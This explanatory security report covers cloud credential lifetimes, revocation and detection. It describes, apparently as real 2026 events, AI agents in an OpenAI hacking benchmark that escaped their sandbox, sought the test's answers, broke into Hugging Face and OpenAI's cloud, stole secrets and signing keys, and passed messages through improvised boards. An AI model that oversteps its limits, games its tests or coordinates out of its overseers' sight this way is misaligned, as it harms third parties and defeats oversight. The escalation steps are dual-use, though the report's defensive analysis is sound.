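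Programs have to request short-lived tokens more often. A program that replaces its token every 15 minutes makes 96 requests a day, compared with 24 for a one-hour token and one for a 24-hour token. Microsoft describes the choice of lifetime as a trade-off between performance and how long a thief can use a stolen token. Azure keeps managed identity tokens for about a day, partly so that programs can continue during a fault.

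### Calculating the exposure

Suppose a thief has copied a token but can no longer reach the workload it came from. Let R be the time left before the token expires, and D the time the defenders take to notice the theft and block the token. The thief can use the token for

exposure = min(R, D)

which means the shorter of the two. If the thief's code is still running in the workload, it can collect each new token as it arrives. AWS makes new credentials available on a virtual machine at least five minutes before the old ones expire, and Kubernetes starts replacing a pod's token once 80% of its lifetime has passed. The expiry time then makes no difference:

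exposure = D

The table applies both formulas to newly issued tokens. In the last row, "block" means that the defenders remove the thief's code and block its tokens at the same time.

| What the thief has | Blocked after 10 minutes | Blocked after 4 hours | Blocked after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a 15-minute token | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| A copy of a one-hour token | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
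| A copy of a 24-hour token | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| A copy of a long-lived key | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Code still running in the workload, with 15-minute, one-hour or 24-hour tokens | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |

Short lifetimes help most when the thief has only a copy of the credentials and the defenders are slow. Short lifetimes would have changed little at Capital One, where the intruder could request new credentials for as long as the firewall relayed requests. A thief who can repeat the theft belongs in the last row, even if they can't run code in the workload.

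If defenders remove the thief's code but don't block the tokens, the last stolen token keeps working until it expires. If they remove the code after four hours, the total exposure could be 4 hours 15 minutes with 15-minute tokens, 5 hours with one-hour tokens, and 28 hours with 24-hour tokens. After an operator deletes an infected Azure workload, a stolen token may still work for another day.

The November 2025 intruder needed about eight minutes to get an administrator's keys, so even a 15-minute token can last long enough for an attack. If an equally fast thief steals a token at a random moment, and the program replaces its token only when it expires, a 15-minute token has at least eight minutes left 47% of the time. The chance is 87% for a one-hour token and over 99% for a 24-hour token. Programs that replace their tokens early improve the thief's odds. If a program replaces a 15-minute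 token at 80% of its lifetime, the stolen token always has at least three minutes left, and it has eight or more 58% of the time.

Both formulas apply to the stolen credential but not to any long-lived key the thief creates with it, so a short lifetime works best with a role that cannot create keys or change permissions.

### Blocking a token before it expires

A temporary credential usually carries its own expiry time, and a service can often accept it without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Cancelling a single token would therefore require an extra check on each request. Most providers instead offer a way to block the identity behind the token, which can also interrupt legitimate programs using that identity.

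AWS checks a role's permissions on every request, so an operator can make a credential useless by changing what the role may do, even though the credential itself remains valid (AWS, *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that denies everything to credentials issued before a cutoff time, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future to give the change time to spread. Everyone using the role loses access and has to get new credentials, but a thief with code in the workload can get them too.

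Uptycs, a security company, found that after a revocation a virtual machine's metadata service can keep supplying the revoked credentials for about six hours, so the legitimate program may have to wait for working ones. To force a refresh, the operator can stop and start the machine (a reboot isn't enough) or attach a new role.

An operator can also block one session without affecting others, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. The deny rule can name the session, or a "source identity" recorded when the session began. The source identity cannot change afterwards and carries over when the session takes on another role, so the rule can still apply after a thief switches roles. But someone must have set up this recording beforehand, and policy changes may take a few minutes to apply. By then, a thief as fast as the one in the AKS case could have finished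 copying credentials.

AWS's date-based rule does not affect requests signed directly with a long-lived key, like the one stolen in the coding test, so the operator has to disable the key. The thief may already have used it to create a session lasting up to 36 hours, so the operator should also deny the user's permissions.

Google Cloud offers no way to cancel a service account's token. In its guide to compromised credentials, Google tells operators to disable or delete the account, or to apply a deny policy that blocks sensitive calls. Disabling the account immediately cuts off every workload that uses it. Google advises waiting at least 60 minutes before turning it back on, or up to 12 hours if the organisation allows longer tokens, so that the stolen token has expired. Shorter token lifetimes therefore also make the response less disruptive. So does giving each agent its own account, because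 disabling one then stops only that agent.

Azure's managed identities are harder to cut off. Deleting one stops it from getting new tokens, but Azure RBAC, the system that checks permissions on Azure resources, keeps accepting old tokens until they expire. Operators cannot force a token to refresh early, and changes to an identity's permissions can take several hours to apply.

Microsoft has done the opposite for some other Azure tokens, giving them longer lifetimes but cancelling them faster. If both the program and the service it calls support continuous access evaluation, a token can last 24 to 28 hours, but Microsoft cancels it almost at once after certain events, such as when someone disables the account. Compared with a one-hour token that nobody can cancel, this is better if the defenders respond within the hour and worse if they don't. With the three-day response in the table, the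 thief could use the longer token until it expired. Microsoft's answers on managed identities don't mention this kind of early cancellation.

Kubernetes comes closest to cancelling a single token. It can bind a token to a particular pod, and the cluster rejects that token about a minute after the pod is deleted, even if the token had months left. Deleting the pod is therefore a useful response to a theft like the one on AKS, as long as the operator also removes the malicious package from whatever delivered it. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry, without checking with the cluster, will still accept the token.

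### Limiting where a token works

Defenders can also make a stolen credential fail outside the environment it was meant for. This does not depend on anyone noticing the theft, although an alert when a credential is used from an unexpected place can help.

A data perimeter can restrict long-lived keys to expected networks too, which might have made the key from the coding test useless on the thief's own computer. On Google Cloud, the security company Netskope recommends combining lists of permitted addresses with VPC Service Controls, which put a boundary around a company's Google services. A company that does this has to know where its legitimate calls come from, which is difficult if its release system runs on rented machines with changing addresses. A thief who takes over another machine on the permitted network can still use the stolen credential from there.

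Providers can also bind a token to a machine. Google Cloud does this with a certificate for its agent identities, but it lists no such binding for ordinary service account tokens. Binding stops a thief who copies only the token, but a thief who can also read the certificate's private key inside the agent's environment could copy both. Google can't revoke agent identity tokens either, so a thief who makes calls from inside the agent can use the current token until it expires, by default within an hour.

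A token's audience is the service that should accept it. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, a design proposal for the current tokens, older tokens had no audience, so any service that received one could pose as the sender to any other service. With an audience, a token meant for a storage service fails when a thief presents it to the cluster's control plane. But if a developer doesn't name an audience, Kubernetes defaults to the control plane, where an intruder would most want to use the token.

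Azure access tokens likewise work for only one service, so a thief can't use a storage token to create machines. But any code on an Azure machine can request a token for another service from the metadata service, limited by the permissions of the machine's identities. Google Cloud offers a narrower kind of token that opens only specified files in Cloud Storage. A program outside the agent could request one and pass it to the agent, which then couldn't reach the rest of the storage unless it could also get the broader token.

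An audience limits where an existing token can be used, but it doesn't restrict a caller who is allowed to request new tokens. trackr.live notes that such a caller can name the control plane as the audience, and that someone who steals the token-signing key can write in any audience a service will accept. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 requested and received 24-hour tokens and later stole a signing key.

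## Hugging Face, July 2026: from one worker to cluster administrator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents looked for the test's answers instead and concluded that Hugging Face might store them. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

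The agents left their test environment through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. They ran code on a data-processing worker at Hugging Face by uploading a dataset whose settings the worker treated as code. They went from running code in one pod to having administrator access in under 13 hours, mostly by using credentials they found along the way.

The agents went from a worker to cluster administrator on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day of the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions for that day, and Hugging Face's replay of the events, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, which sells access-control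 software, follows that timeline step by step and quotes from it at length.

### Passwords in the worker's environment

On 10 July, before the agents could run anything at Hugging Face, one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, which let it upload files under other people's accounts. Revoking those tokens would probably only have delayed the agents, since anyone can open an account.

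Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker opened the files and returned their contents, including its environment variables, which held AWS keys and a permanent password for an internal database. OpenAI puts this at 04:38 UTC. By 05:04, the agents had posted live credentials on a message board they had improvised, where agents in other test runs could get them.

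According to Delinea, the agents first tried to make the worker fetch web addresses, including the metadata service's, much as the Capital One intruder did with the firewall. Hugging Face's software checked each address against a list of permitted ones and rejected them all. The list did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

Delinea concludes that a flaw letting an outsider read a program's files exposes at least every credential the program keeps there. Hugging Face could have reduced that exposure by opening strangers' datasets in a separate process with no credentials. An agent used the database password at 19:59, more than fifteen hours after the first read, and the password still worked because it had no expiry date. A one-hour credential copied that morning would have failed, although by evening the agents were running code on the worker and could have collected a new one. Hugging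 Face found no changes to the database and no sign of bulk copying.

### How a node's cloud role became a cluster identity

Hugging Face had not yet blocked pods from reaching the metadata service, so agents running code on a worker could request the credentials of the node's AWS role from it. The script they left on each worker uploaded these temporary credentials when it started. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which its agents ran code, so the agents could replace credentials as they expired.

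In EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, a role also works as a login to the cluster. The security firm Calif describes the part of EKS that connects the two, and trackr.live explains how the agent used it:

1. The caller uses its role's credentials to sign a request that asks AWS which identity they belong to.
2. It gives the signed request to the cluster instead of sending it to AWS.
3. The cluster sends the request on to AWS, which replies with the name of the role.
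4. The cluster looks up that name in a table that matches AWS roles with Kubernetes permissions.

Because nodes log in to the cluster with their AWS credentials, a company doesn't have to issue its machines a second set of passwords. But each node's credentials then have two lists of permissions, one in AWS and one in the cluster, and an auditor who reads only the AWS list will miss what the role can do in Kubernetes. A data perimeter doesn't stop a thief from using stolen credentials to log in to the cluster, because the request reaches AWS from the cluster, not from the thief's machine.

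However, a perimeter could have blocked the agents' direct calls to AWS. The company Everywan, working from Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents used the node's credentials to call AWS from outside addresses between 17:33 and 23:37 on 11 July.

The agents did no known damage in AWS, but that is poor evidence that the controls there would stop an intruder who wanted to destroy something. Delinea reports that every destructive call was a dry run, which checks whether a call would succeed without carrying it out.

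### Refused as the node, accepted as the storage driver

In one case OpenAI describes, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, logged in to the cluster as a node. The node's permissions inside the cluster were narrow. The agent could read the details of that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

Another agent found a way around these limits. After logging in as the node, it requested new tokens for the storage driver, the component that attaches disks to pods, and the cluster issued tokens valid for 24 hours. trackr.live points out that nodes routinely request tokens for the pods they run, and that the agent used the documented method rather than stealing tokens. The agent then checked the storage driver's permissions, which included creating pods anywhere in the cluster.

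The node's real reach was therefore wider than its own permissions, as the test user's had been in the November 2025 intrusion:

reach(node) = P(node) ∪ P(A₁) ∪ P(A₂) ∪ … ∪ P(Aₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the service accounts of the pods running on the node, P lists each account's permissions, and ∪ again means "together with". Storage drivers usually run a pod on every node, so an intruder who took over any node could probably have used this driver's permissions. To know what a compromised node can do, a cluster owner has to look at the most powerful pod on it.

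Shorter-lived tokens would have changed little, because the agent could have requested more whenever it needed them, and by the end of the evening it had used its new identities to take over a node and read the cluster's secrets. Recent versions of Kubernetes limit which services a node can request tokens for, but according to trackr.live this would very likely not have blocked the request, because it does not limit which accounts the tokens belong to. Narrowing the storage driver's role would have worked. According to Delinea, Hugging Face counted the role among its mistakes.

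### From a pod to the whole node

At 19:53, by Hugging Face's timeline, the agent used the storage driver's permission to create a privileged pod, which lacks most of the barriers between a container and its machine. The pod had the node's file system attached, and from there the agent became root, the user with full control of a Linux machine. It then placed self-restarting pods on eleven nodes, so deleting them one at a time would not have removed it.

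Kubernetes admission control can check each new pod against a set of rules before starting it. Hugging Face had no rule against privileged pods or pods that mount the node's files. Such a rule would have stopped this step even though the storage driver's role was excessive. The role could still have been misused, since an ordinary pod can run under another service account and use its permissions.

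OpenAI's report describes the step differently. It says an agent used newly requested tokens and access to the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node, to enter a privileged workload and then the node. If that workload was one of Hugging Face's own, a rule about new pods would not have prevented the takeover. Hugging Face would also have had to run fewer privileged pods.

### One object with 136 keys

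Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agent read the cluster's secrets. Kubernetes stores these in objects that can each hold many entries, and one production object held 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as writing that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it."

Kubernetes grants access to a secret object as a whole, so a program that needed one of the 136 keys had to be able to read all of them. If Hugging Face had kept a separate object for each service, an intruder with one service's permissions could have read only that service's keys. Separate objects would not have stopped an identity that could read every object in the cluster, so the company would also have had to narrow that identity's permissions.

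Encryption did not protect the secrets. According to trackr.live, EKS now encrypts stored secrets by default, but the cluster decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them. This encryption protects against disk theft, but the agent had sent an ordinary, authorised request.

The agents also copied some of what they took to public storage, and OpenAI reports that they placed secret objects there for other agents to download and decrypt. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that outside researchers found two public repositories the agents had used and recovered 510 files, including command output and stolen files whose contents were largely intact. Because other people could have found the same repositories, Hugging Face had to replace the exposed credentials even after it knew that the intruder was a test that had gone wrong.

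### One credential for every cluster

One of the 136 keys belonged to an internal connector that Hugging Face used to reach its Kubernetes clusters. Every cluster accepted the same connector credential, and Hugging Face had put the connector in Kubernetes' built-in administrator group, whose members have unrestricted access. Hugging Face says that impersonating the connector gave the agent administrator rights on two clusters within one second, at 22:43. One request also returned the address of every cluster the connector served, about 54 by OpenAI's count.

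The intruder moved quickly because of the credential, and trackr.live remarks that a person with the same key would have got just as far, though later in the day. With separate credentials for each cluster, a stolen credential would have opened only one cluster, and the logs would have shown which cluster's credential the intruder was using. Delinea adds that a credential shared by every cluster is very hard to narrow during recovery, because any restriction has to suit all the clusters at once.

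The connector probably didn't need administrator rights everywhere. If its job was to let staff into the clusters, it could have passed on each person's identity and permissions. An agent with the connector's key would still have needed a staff member's login.

### Into the private network and the source code

Another of the 136 keys could be used repeatedly to add machines to Hugging Face's Tailscale virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that connects a company's computers wherever they are. Tailscale (2026) reports that the agent copied the key to external sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days. Each machine got the same network access as the machines that test and build Hugging Face's software.

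Tailscale argues that the key was unnecessary, because it offers a method in which the cloud provider vouches for a machine and no enrolment key has to be stored. Tailscale is recommending its own product, but the argument fits this case. A machine in someone else's sandbox could not have shown that it was one of Hugging Face's build machines, though an agent already running on a real build machine could still have joined the network from there.

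Hugging Face had restricted access to its source code by network location. OpenAI says the agents used the VPN to get around that restriction and downloaded four private repositories. The restriction was a sensible second barrier, but the agents got past both barriers by reading the secrets stored in the cluster, which included the keys to the network and the repositories.

The repository credential also allowed changes, and an agent altered a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the main code. This started an automated job that ran a small program to send a signal over the network. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's rules on what its build system may execute stopped malicious edits to the build scripts, and none of the agent's changes went into a release. The rules worked because the build system checked the change when running it, even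 though it came from an identity with write permission.

### Why a stolen signing key outlasts stolen tokens

The agents also took a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Services check a token's signature with the matching public key, so anyone who holds the private key can create a token for any user, with any expiry time, that passes this check. A service may still refuse the token for another reason, such as the named user lacking permission.

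A thief with a copied token can use it for min(R, D): until it expires or until the defenders block it, whichever comes first. A thief with the signing key can write a new token each time the old one expires, so R drops out of the calculation. The defenders have to withdraw the public key, and each service has to notice that they have done so. For any one service,

exposure = K + C

where K is the time the defenders take to withdraw the key, and C is the time until the service next updates its saved list of trusted keys. Suppose the defenders withdraw the key after three days. A service that updates its list every ten minutes will accept forged tokens for at most three days and ten minutes, and a service that updates every twelve hours may accept them for three and a half days. A copied 24-hour token would have expired after one day in both cases. trackr.live says some services do update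 on timers of several hours, and that few companies have written down which ones.

Forged tokens are also harder to trace. Hugging Face's own software can log the tokens it issues, but a token the thief creates elsewhere leaves no such record. Investigators can only look for where someone used it.

A company can keep the signing key in a cloud key service or a dedicated hardware device that signs on request and never releases the key. AWS's key service now supports the type of key Hugging Face was using. However, trackr.live warns that if the program that issues tokens can get the key service to sign anything, an intruder who takes over that program can too. It recommends putting a small separate service in front of the key to check who each token is for and how long it will last before requesting a signature. Every new token then depends on a call to the key service, so tokens take longer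 to issue, and the company can't issue any while the key service is down.

Hugging Face replaced its key after the intrusion.

### Where the two accounts differ

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it worked from its own logs and some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from the outside sandbox the agents had used as a base. OpenAI had the records of its own test runs. The accounts agree on the general course of events but not on how far the agents got. The Hugging Face column below follows the timeline reported by Delinea, Everywan and trackr.live, and all times are UTC.

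| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sign of code on a worker | 10:10 on 11 July, when an agent read the pod's cluster token | 16:07 on 11 July, the first confirmed command |
| Nodes taken over | Root on one node, then pods on eleven | Root on at least one |
| Clusters with administrator access | Two within one second, then most of those that accepted the shared credential | One, plus a privileged pod in another |
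| First VPN enrolment | 21:23 on 11 July | 22:59 on 12 July |
| What forged tokens opened | The agents' own private datasets | A private 731 MB file in a user's account |

OpenAI gives the figure of under 13 hours. Hugging Face's times give a similar result, with 12 hours and 33 minutes between the first cluster token and administrator rights. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents took only about eight hours to get from their first command to the connector, so its figure of under 13 hours probably extends to the early hours of 12 July, when agents created a privileged pod in one connected cluster and another pod in a second.

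OpenAI and Hugging Face may report different cluster counts because they counted different things. OpenAI describes its agent's administrator access as "read-only inventory access", which suggests that it counted what the agent did, while Hugging Face seems to have counted the clusters where the credential worked. Hugging Face's count is safer for planning a clean-up, because an intruder may have used access that no log shows.

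The disagreement about forged tokens matters more to customers. If OpenAI is right, the stolen signing key opened at least one user's private file. Hugging Face says the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, whose names suggest material for cybersecurity tests. The file OpenAI describes came from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, so it may be in one of the five.

### The alert that paged nobody

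According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and the connection between several of them revealed the compromise. But the system did not raise the alert's severity or call the engineer on duty. The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last action in its timeline is from Monday afternoon.

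An earlier call could have made a large difference. In the November 2025 intrusion, the company had eight minutes to stop the intruder from becoming an administrator. Here, by Hugging Face's times, almost ten hours passed between the first reading of a cluster token and the privileged pod, and another half hour passed before the agent began reading the stored secrets. An engineer alerted when the pod appeared would have had nearly three hours to disable the connector's credential before the agent used it.

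trackr.live suggests which events deserve such an alert. A node that asks the cluster for a list of its own permissions is unusual, because nodes have little reason to ask, though some management tools do so regularly. Requests for tokens are a much worse signal on their own, since every node makes them all day long. An alert becomes useful if it compares each request with the pods running on that node, and reports only requests for accounts that have no pod there. That comparison might have missed the storage driver, if one of its pods was running on the compromised node.

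These alerts require the cluster's control-plane logs, which EKS does not keep unless the customer turns them on. AWS's GuardDuty can separately report when someone uses a node's credentials from outside AWS or from another customer's account. If the activity goes on long enough, however, GuardDuty may come to treat the new address as normal and stop reporting it, so a team that waits for a second warning before acting may never get one.

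During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse the thousands of actions recorded in the logs, but the models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

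### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Rebuilding the nodes was necessary because the agent's pods restarted themselves, and new credentials would have helped little while the agent could still read them.

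Two of the changes affect the path the agents took through the cluster. Pods can no longer reach the metadata service, so code in a worker cannot get the node's role from it and use that role to log in to the cluster. Delinea considers this the most valuable single change in the chain, and it required only a configuration setting. Hugging Face also made its admission controls stricter. If these now reject privileged pods, an intruder who got the storage driver's tokens another way could no longer use them to take over a node as the agent did.

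Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This works only if the system recognises the signal as serious, which it failed to do in July. The company can test this by staging a harmless version of the same sequence on a Saturday night and checking whether a responder gets an alert.

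## OpenAI's research cloud, July 2026: what an alert on unusual API calls achieved

At Hugging Face, the system that detected the agents did not call the engineer on duty. OpenAI also got an alert, on Sunday 19 July, while agents in its cybersecurity tests were breaking into its research cloud. Staff investigated and began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, by which time the agents had read 956 stored secrets.

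### What the agents reached

Agents attacked OpenAI's own networks between 13 and 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One way in was Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to the test environments. On 13 July agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its tokens. On 19 July agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found signing-key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left where anyone could read them without logging in to the server. They forged an administrator's token, and Artifactory accepted it. Because they could make another token at any time, they didn't need to hide a program on the server to keep their access.

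According to OpenAI's technical report, agents took tokens for OpenAI's software build system from the disk of a compromised worker that day. They also used cloud service credentials they had found to list the secret store and read 956 entries, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and created load balancers that accepted traffic from the internet and passed it to the machines behind them, which may have exposed part of the test infrastructure to outsiders. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

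It is hard to see why any worker's credentials should open 956 secrets. The support agent's role in the earlier example was also too broad. The sensor credentials are also a worry because an intruder might use them to interfere with the tool meant to detect intrusions. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried this.

This account comes from OpenAI alone. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. However, METR (2026) focused on 7 to 13 July and did not investigate the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

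### Five and a half hours

OpenAI's table of events gives a time for most of the steps. All times are UTC.

| Time | Since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0:00 | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related API calls by Artifactory's roles |
| 14:43 | 2:40 | Agents read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | 3:56 | Agents became root on a Kubernetes node through a publicly known Linux flaw |
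| 16:35 | 4:32 | Agents created a privileged pod with access to the node's files |
| 16:48 | 4:45 | An agent created an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5:34 | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 00:55 next day | 12:52 | Responders deleted that administrator account |

Stopping the tests within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have prevented the theft of the secrets. Stopping them after three hours would have been too late for that, but still almost an hour before the agents took over the node. Patching the Linux flaw would have blocked the takeover but not the theft, which happened 76 minutes earlier.

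OpenAI doesn't explain the delay. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI says nothing at the time connected the alert to Hugging Face.

Unlike most victims, OpenAI could switch off the intruders, because they were agents running inside its own tests. A company facing an outside intruder has to revoke the credentials instead, which brings delays and side effects. Ending the tests still left OpenAI a lot to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six of the agents' pods and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster.

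Within about a day, the alert also led OpenAI to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. The alert came too late to protect the secrets.

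### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test made themselves administrators of Artifactory through a flaw in how it renewed tokens. The next day, the monitoring tool detected a port sweep in the research environment, meaning that a program was trying many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

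The agents first ran their own code on Artifactory on 29 June. By late on 4 July their traffic had made the server unavailable. On 5 July, responders investigating the failure found that the agents had administrator access and took the server offline, eight days after the port sweep. The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders in June had seen it and another team had noticed an agent using it in late May. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had internet access again and were building a new board.

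The June alert was therefore accurate, and its recipients correctly identified the source. They seem to have taken the source as a sufficient explanation for the activity. That is an easy mistake during a test of hacking skills, where some hostile activity is normal, but even a company's own agent with an assigned task can do something nobody approved.

Stopping the test in June would have prevented the agents from running code on Artifactory that week. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since agents found a new way out of the rebuilt server within a day of the restart. Preventing the attack would have required staff to ask why separate agents were talking to one another and to fix it before resuming the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers these missed signals. OpenAI's technical report says some of them "could have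 triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says "should have".

### How an alert on API calls works

Detection software compares new entries in the control-plane log with fixed rules, the past behaviour of the same identity, or both. A fixed rule might flag any new administrator. A comparison with past behaviour, known as the baseline, might flag a role that reads a secret for the first time.

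AWS's GuardDuty does both. Its model evaluates the API requests in an account and considers who made each one, where it came from and which action it requested, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, lists rules for the Hugging Face intrusion that cover much the same ground on AWS and Kubernetes. Several of the signals fit intrusions described earlier:

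- **An identity check.** A thief with an unfamiliar key often starts by asking the cloud whose key it is. The agent in the poisoned coding test did so 13 seconds after reading the key. Elastic has a rule for identities that make this call for the first time.
- **Permission checks and refusals.** An intruder tests what a credential can do, as the one in November 2025 did by trying roles with promising names. A program that has worked for months rarely gets a series of refusals.
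- **One credential at many addresses.** Elastic's rule counts the addresses that use one token, so the November intruder's trick of changing address with each request would make a thief more conspicuous.
- **Many secrets in a short time.** A program normally reads the few secrets it needs.
- **New identities or keys.** Both can outlast the stolen credential.

An alert on bulk reading could have reduced the loss on 19 July if it had set off an automatic block. OpenAI doesn't say how fast the agents read the secrets, but at one a second they would have needed about 16 minutes to read all 956. If the alert had fired at the twentieth secret, they would have read about 80 if the block took effect one minute later, or about 320 if it took five minutes.

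A company also has to decide which alerts wake someone up. GuardDuty's default severity ratings for its findings are not a good guide to which calls lead to control of an account.

| What GuardDuty reports | Default severity |
|---|---|
| Use of a virtual machine's credentials from outside AWS | High |
| Use of those credentials from another AWS account | High, or Medium if the accounts are affiliated |
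| Unusual listing of resources | Low |
| Unusual reading of secrets | Medium |
| Unusual creation of keys | Medium |
| Unusual changes to permissions | Medium |
| Unusual copying through backups or replication | High |
| Unusual deletion or tampering | High |
| Someone switching off the control-plane log | Low |

If a team pages its engineer only for findings rated High, an attacker could steal every secret in the account and then change its permissions without the engineer being paged. The ratings make more sense as estimates of how likely a finding is to be an attack, since administrators often change permissions for good reasons. But a delayed response matters most for calls that open up further access, and several of those are rated Medium.

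### Credentials used in the wrong place

GuardDuty's most specific findings on credential theft depend on where the credentials are used. AWS issues a machine's role credentials to that machine, so their use anywhere else is suspicious, whatever the API call. GuardDuty has long reported their use from outside AWS. A thief could avoid this finding by using the credentials from a machine in another AWS account until January 2022, when AWS (2022) added a finding for such use. GuardDuty now also covers credentials from Lambda functions and, as Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials* reports, from containers in ECS.

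These findings would suit the thefts at Capital One and Hugging Face, where the intruders used a role's credentials from outside. Like a data perimeter, they would miss an agent that makes damaging calls from its own machine. The general model of unusual calls might still flag them if they differ enough from the agent's usual work.

Legitimate traffic can also look like theft, for example when a company sends its cloud traffic out through its own offices or through a central network in another AWS account. AWS tells customers who trust the outside address to archive the finding automatically with a suppression rule. That is reasonable, but the rule also hides a thief who gains access to the network behind that address, so a company should limit each rule to a single address or account and review it periodically.

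GuardDuty makes a similar adjustment automatically when it learns to treat a thief's continuing activity as normal. It still reports activity from other outside sources, and it reassesses a learned source if that source's behaviour changes. AWS doesn't say how long the learning takes. After a first finding, a team has to check the log to know whether the calls have stopped.

### Records that someone has to switch on

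An alert can only use the records it receives, and GuardDuty analyses file reads from storage buckets for theft only if the customer enables the S3 Protection option. Without it, GuardDuty could notice an intruder like the one at Capital One listing the buckets, but not copying the files. GuardDuty's finding for unusual copying covers only control-plane operations, such as making a snapshot of a database.

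EKS control-plane logs and logs of commands run inside AgentCore agents are also off by default. GuardDuty can flag someone disabling the logging of Bedrock model calls, but this could not have helped the company attacked in November 2025, which was not logging those calls.

Logging everything can strain storage and staff because data-plane events far outnumber control-plane events. A busy program may read thousands of files for every change anyone makes to the account. A company with limited storage and staff can start by logging the control plane, then add file-level records for its most important buckets.

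### Why agents cause false alarms

An agent's API calls change from task to task, so each new task can look like an intrusion when compared with a baseline of past calls. A baseline works well for a program that makes the same five calls every day.

The numbers are discouraging even for a fairly accurate alert. Let n be the number of agent-days in a year (one agent working for one day), f the share of ordinary agent-days on which the alert fires wrongly, and h the number of real thefts it catches. The share of alerts that are real is

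h / (h + f × n)

Suppose a company runs 500 agents every day, so n is 182,500 agent-days a year, and the alert catches two thefts a year. If f, the share of ordinary agent-days on which the alert fires wrongly, is 1%, staff get about 1,825 false alarms a year, or five a day, and only one alert in about 900 is real. Staff will soon stop reading the alerts. If f falls to 0.01%, there are about 18 false alarms a year and one alert in ten is real, which is few enough false alarms for staff to take the alerts seriously.

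Combining signals is one way to reduce false alarms. If two independent signals each fire wrongly on 1% of days, both fire wrongly on the same day only 0.01% of the time. With agents, signals often aren't independent, because a new task may bring new calls, a new destination and a burst of reading all at once. Elastic recommends matching records from different places, such as a record of a program collecting credentials on the machine and a later record of unusual control-plane calls made with them. A new task is less likely to produce that pair, though an agent whose job involves credentials may produce it every day.

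Elastic also advises against trusting everything an approved agent does. It says a team can filter out routine events, such as an agent installing packages on a build machine, but should keep alerts on the steps that matter in any theft, including collecting credentials and later using them. Elastic sells these rules and does not claim they would catch every variant of the attack or a tool designed to evade them.

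Separate, narrow roles make detection easier as well as limiting damage. When many agents share one account, as they did by default on Vertex AI, the account's baseline mixes all their habits, so a thief's calls are harder to spot. If each agent has its own role, defenders can compare its calls with its own history. If that role permits only a few actions, a refused call is some evidence of an attack, although agents also try forbidden workarounds when no attacker is involved.

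Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion noticed behavior that suggested an AI attacker, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These signs do little to distinguish an intruder from a company's own agents, because those agents make the same mistakes. Elastic suggests using them as background during an investigation rather than to justify blocking.

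### Decoy credentials

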